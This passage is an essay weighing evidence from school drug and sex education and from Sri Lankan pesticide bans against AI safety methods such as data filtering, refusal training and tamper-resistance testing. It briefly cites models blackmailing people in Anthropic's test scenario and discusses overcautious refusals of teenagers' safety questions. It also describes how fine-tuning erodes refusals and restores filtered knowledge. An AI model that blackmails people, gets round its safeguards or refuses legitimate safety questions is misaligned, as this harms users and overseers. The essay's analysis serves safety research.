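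The share of pupils who could describe how to recognise an opioid overdose rose from 1% to 42%. Pupils also reported using less marijuana and alcohol, although the course did not expressly aim to reduce use. Some lessons seem to have had the wrong effect, since more pupils agreed afterwards that alcohol helps people deal with uncomfortable feelings. More also believed that their classmates used drugs, which may have undermined the advertising campaign. Since reported use fell here, that belief evidently doesn't always lead to more drug use.

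Fischer's study had no control group, so it can't show that the lessons caused the fall in reported use. Pupils who had just spent a semester on drug education may also have answered more cautiously. The Drug Policy Alliance recruited New York teachers who wanted to use its course, then trained and coached the teachers in the study, so ordinary schools might get weaker results. The gain in knowledge about overdoses is easier to credit to the course, because few pupils would have learned the signs by chance in one semester. But the survey only tested whether pupils could describe an overdose, so it doesn't show whether they would recognise one and get help.

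### Lessons and services

Supporters of harm-reduction lessons often point to the success of the approach among adults. Much of that evidence comes from services for people who already use drugs. Fischer, for example, cites research on methadone treatment and deaths among heroin users, and on HIV prevention among people who inject drugs. *Facilitators of and obstacles to practitioners' adoption of harm reduction*, a 2024 review, also finds promising results among adults who use drugs without injecting them. Most of the research it describes on adolescents is about school alcohol programmes, with little on cannabis.

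Evidence that methadone prevents deaths doesn't show that teaching 13-year-olds about drugs will do the same. Methadone gives a person dependent on heroin a safer substitute, and a clean needle removes a source of infection. These services change someone's immediate circumstances, but a lesson gives a pupil information that may be useful months or years later, if the pupil remembers it and acts on it, perhaps while drunk and among friends. In the first survey in Perth, before the lessons began, most pupils said that they usually had no more than a sip or taste of alcohol on a day when they drank.

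## How far evidence about pupils applies to models

Evidence from 13-year-olds could be an even poorer guide to language models than evidence from methadone clinics is to lessons for 13-year-olds. Some AI researchers nevertheless use childhood as a pattern for training. Maini and colleagues drew on developmental psychology for their refusal dialogues and believe that their best results came from methods that mirror how people teach. They write that safety "is not about censorship", and that human morality comes from careful instruction. But their paper cites no studies of children, and the evidence for their ideas comes from their experiments on models.

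*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) takes the comparison further. It proposes rewriting the whole training corpus as the experiences of a single "I", who reads *Moby Dick*, learns about forestry from a kind grandfather, and meets simple ideas before difficult moral dilemmas. Aydin and colleagues expect this to make a model's knowledge hard to separate from its values. The paper reports no experiments. A footnote warns against relying too heavily on human comparisons, but adds that humans are the only example we have of aligning a generally intelligent organism.

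*Formal Raising* (2026) points out that this proposal doesn't specify how anyone could check which values the model had absorbed. Parents can't inspect a child's values either, but a mistake in training a model could affect millions of users, far more people than a mistake in raising one child.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* gives some experimental support to the idea that models, like children, should be taught things in a certain order. In its experiments, models that began with safe text often did best. Developers can use this result whether or not the reason for it has anything to do with childhood.

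### Who is the pupil?

Teenagers in abstinence-only programmes have motives of their own, including desire and curiosity, and they listen to their friends whatever the teacher leaves out. A model trained without virology papers doesn't go looking for them once training ends, or pick up their content from friends as a teenager might. Models can behave as if they had goals, as they did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, but a goal written into a prompt is different from a desire that develops during puberty.

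The motive to seek dangerous knowledge usually comes from the user, who can also give the model documents or train it further. The user may therefore be a better match for the pupil than the model is, and the model may be more like a school library. Filtering is like removing books, and refusal training is like teaching the librarian to say no, but neither changes what the user wants. The school trials give some evidence about what curious young people do when adults leave things out, but none of them studied people who wanted to hurt others.

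The comparison with pupils has two versions that are easy to confuse. Maini's team argues for moral education as a way to shape how the model behaves, so the pupil in their argument is the model. In the argument that filtering will fail just as abstinence-only classes did, the pupil has to be the user, because only the user has a desire that ignorance does not remove. A trial that supports one of these arguments may be irrelevant to the other.

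The lessons are also a poor match for the methods used on models. The four federally funded abstinence programmes taught children to wait but couldn't promote contraception, so they combined a norm with a gap in knowledge. In models these come from separate methods, the gap from filtering and the norm from refusal training. The programmes' failure could count against either method, and the trial can't show which.

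### What the lessons leave out

Dworkin and Santelli object that abstinence-only teaching withholds "health- and life-saving information" from teenagers. They note that many international agreements treat access to accurate information about HIV and sexual health as a basic human right. The objection is strong because knowing about contraception helps teenagers protect themselves. Instructions for making a virus more infectious mainly endanger other people, and someone who can't get them from a chatbot is no less safe. The objection therefore has little force against a filter that removes only such material.

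The evidence about pupils is a stronger argument against some other refusals by models. If a teenager asks a chatbot whether it is dangerous to drink while taking a particular drug, the risk falls mostly on the person asking, as it does in a school drug lesson. A model that refuses, or that never learned the answer, leaves the teenager as unprepared as an abstinence-only class would. The school trials found no sign that lessons on condoms encouraged sex, and the Australian lessons on safer drinking didn't encourage drinking. That is a fairly good reason to answer such questions, even though a chatbot is not a teacher.

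Much of virology falls between these cases because it is dual-use. The evidence from schools doesn't show how to weigh virology's benefits against its dangers, because a lesson on condoms has no comparable use as a weapon.

Another 2026 paper, *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, gives a reason to treat the two kinds of question differently. It argues that alignment often depends on context and preferences, while capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get round them. School lessons are closer to alignment, because a teacher hopes that pupils will make good decisions and nobody expects a lesson to stop a pupil who is determined to get drunk. O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between propensities and knowledge.

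### Restricting dangerous products

Governments restrict dangerous things as well as educating people about them, and restriction may be a closer parallel to filtering. Sri Lanka is one of the best-studied cases. In the mid-1990s it had one of the highest suicide rates in the world. Pesticides, which many farming families kept at home, accounted for about 80% of the deaths. The government banned the most hazardous products in stages.

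Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to study the bans the government phased in between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015, the rate of suicide by pesticide fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people. The rate by all other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1, and the overall rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3.

More people may have turned to other methods than those figures suggest. In 2015 there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend before the bans predicted, but only 495 fewer suicides overall. Suicides by other methods may therefore have offset nearly half of the reduction, though this is a rough figure because the two estimates come from separate statistical models. Even so, the bans probably prevented hundreds of deaths that year.

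Over a longer period the change was much larger. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, from 2020, cites an estimate that the country has cut its suicide rate by 70% since 1995 and saved 93,000 lives, mainly by regulating pesticides. The country did so without fully addressing the social and psychological causes of suicide. Supporters of filtering similarly hope that a filter can make harmful intentions harder to carry out without having to change them.

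The choice of which pesticides to restrict seems to have mattered a great deal. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, analysed the records of 79,780 hospital patients. Earlier research had traced three-quarters of fatal pesticide poisonings to three products. After the government banned them, the share of pesticide patients who died fell by 67%. The government later restricted four much less toxic products for unrelated reasons. Pesticide poisonings did not become less common, and the death rate among pesticide patients roughly doubled from its new low, possibly because some people had switched to more toxic products. The study had no control population and the number of participating hospitals changed over time, so the second result is less certain than the first.

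Dangerous capabilities may also come mainly from a few sources. Bengio and colleagues write that some types of training data contribute disproportionately to them, which favours a narrow filter aimed at those types. A broad filter can do harm, and seems to have done so when Maini's team kept only the safest pages. That harm had a different cause, though, because nobody in the experiment was switching to a more dangerous substitute.

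Farmers appear to have lost little. Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008), in *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning*, compared Sri Lankan harvests with those of neighbouring countries around the time of two earlier bans, in 1995 and 1998. Yields did not drop, and the cost of growing rice did not jump, though harvests vary so much from year to year that a small loss could have gone unnoticed. O'Brien's filtered models similarly kept their general abilities, but the reason farmers lost little applies less well to models. Farmers had an affordable alternative for each crop, whereas a model's knowledge of other subjects can't replace the virology a vaccine researcher needs.

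The comparison with pesticides also breaks down in ways that make filtering look weaker:

- An import ban covers every shop in the country, but a developer's filter covers only that developer's model. A user can try another one.
- Regulators can correct a mistake. After the 1995 ban, farmers turned to a product that also caused many deaths, and the government banned it three years later. Nobody can recall an open-weight model to extend its filter.
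- According to Knipe and colleagues, restricting access works particularly well against impulsive acts, and most self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive. A short delay can save a life if the impulse passes. Building a biological weapon takes long planning, and someone prepared to do that is unlikely to give up because a model needs a day of retraining.

The parallel is therefore closest for closed models and for people who would act on impulse or give up easily. It is a poor guide to how much filtering would hinder a patient, skilled group.

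### Similar results with different causes

The federal abstinence lessons had no measurable lasting effect on behaviour, and Maini's conventionally trained model lost many of its refusals after a little training on school mathematics. Both results suggest that a simple rule against something may not last. However, unrelated lessons don't lead pupils to start having sex, while training on an unrelated subject can weaken a model's refusals because it changes the weights they depend on. The school trials also have no equivalent of O'Brien's filtered models, whose ignorance of specialist biology survived training on Wikipedia, because no school can keep teenagers from hearing about sex.

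Knowledge kept from pupils or models tends to reach them anyway. Pupils in the abstinence programmes had less confidence in condoms but used them as often as other pupils did, perhaps because they also learned about condoms outside school. Researchers have restored some missing knowledge to models with less than $100 of computing. But unlike a pupil, who finds things out unprompted, a model needs someone to give it the right text. A company that keeps its model's weights private and screens what users send therefore has far more control than a head teacher. A model with a search tool is more like a pupil with a phone, though it normally searches because a user has given it a task.

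There is less evidence from schools on whether lessons carry over to new situations. *School-based smoking prevention programs with the promise of long-term effects*, a 2009 review, describes increasing evidence that general programmes to improve behaviour can also reduce smoking, although researchers had not yet replicated the specific findings on tobacco. OpenAI found something comparable when it trained a model on health conversations and the model became less deceptive in other fields. But children in a behaviour programme practise among classmates and teachers whose approval matters to them, whereas training adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Success with one is hardly evidence about the other, so people who favour teaching norms to models should rely on the experiments with models.

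Models can also respond to warnings differently from pupils. A teacher who writes a faulty proof on the board and says "never do this" can expect most of the class to understand. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that language models trained on insecure computer code with similar warnings wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained on the code without warnings and 16.7% for the baseline. The paper attributes this to the models learning which code tends to follow a warning, rather than learning to avoid it. The percentages match 23, 25 and 5 out of 30, so the test may have been small, but the gap from the baseline is wide.

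This seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, in which stories about an AI that considered deceiving someone and decided against it made models behave better. One likely reason for the difference is that those stories ended with the right action, so the model learned to predict the refusal, whereas the model in the coding experiment learned to predict what the warning forbade. A developer would probably do better to explain why something is dangerous than to print the instructions under a warning. That is easy enough with cruelty or fraud but much harder with a laboratory protocol, where the instructions are themselves the knowledge to be taught, and a model can't learn them without learning to predict them or something close to them.

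### Lessons for testing models

The school trials are more useful as a guide to testing, because researchers studying either children or software can make the mistake of stopping too early. The English trial of lessons led by older pupils found a difference in sexual activity at 16 that had disappeared by 18. For a model, the equivalent of a long follow-up is testing with more training, stronger attacks and better tools. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. A safeguard that survives 10,000 steps of retraining may fail at 20,000, or much sooner against a stronger attack, so testers learn more if they keep going until it fails.

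Another mistake is to measure what people say instead of what happens to them. Laboratory tests found no fewer infections among young people who had taken virginity pledges than among those who had not. A model's multiple-choice score is like a pupil's score on a contraception exam, and its refusal rate is like the pupil's stated intentions. Both are easy to collect and worth having, but they can miss the hazardous detail that some unlearned models produce in written answers. A better measure of harm is whether novices who use the model get further with a realistic but harmless laboratory task than novices who don't.

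Labels are also a poor guide to content. Jemmott's successful "abstinence-only" course would not have met the federal criteria for an abstinence programme. "Filtering" is just as loose, covering both Maini's removal of everything not suitable for all ages and O'Brien's removal of one specialist area of biology, which had very different results. Maini and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a training dataset should publish a "report card" with it, showing the distribution of safety scores in a sample and how often harmful phrases from 14 categories appear per million tokens. This would be a clear improvement on the word "filtered", but a count of phrases is unlikely to show whether a dataset teaches a dangerous procedure.

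Most early evaluators of D.A.R.E. analysed pupils as if they were independent of their classmates, and researchers who study pretraining can make the same error. A team may train one model on each kind of data and then ask each model thousands of questions. The questions are like pupils at a single school, and asking more of them can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. Developers could avoid this problem more easily than schools can, since they can train models that differ only in their training data, but the cost of pretraining usually limits them to one run on each kind of data.

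Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) found in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* that educational programmes look more effective when their developers commission the research. *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion*, a 2025 review, found the smallest effects in trials by independent evaluators, at 0.055 standard deviations. The 2009 smoking review called urgently for independent replications, because programme developers had taken part in every evaluation it covered.

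Strang, writing about trials of crime prevention, calls the two common explanations for this pattern the "high fidelity" and "cynical" views. In the high fidelity view, developers get better results because they make sure that people deliver the programme properly. In the cynical view, their stake in the outcome biases the research. When teachers or police officers deliver the programme, it is hard to tell which view is right. The high fidelity view mostly doesn't apply to tests of a published model, because every tester can run the same weights. If outsiders get worse results from those weights, the likely reasons are a harder test or a flaw in the original one. Delivery matters again only when another team tries to repeat the training.

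Most of the evidence on both filtering and teaching comes from the people who developed the methods. Retests are often run by people with a method of their own, as when O'Brien's team retested models from Maini's study. These retests are valuable, but a rival also has a stake in the result. Shared tests would help, because a team couldn't choose attacks that suit its own method. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in research on tamper resistance, where studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. The team behind it ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and published the software so that others can do the same.
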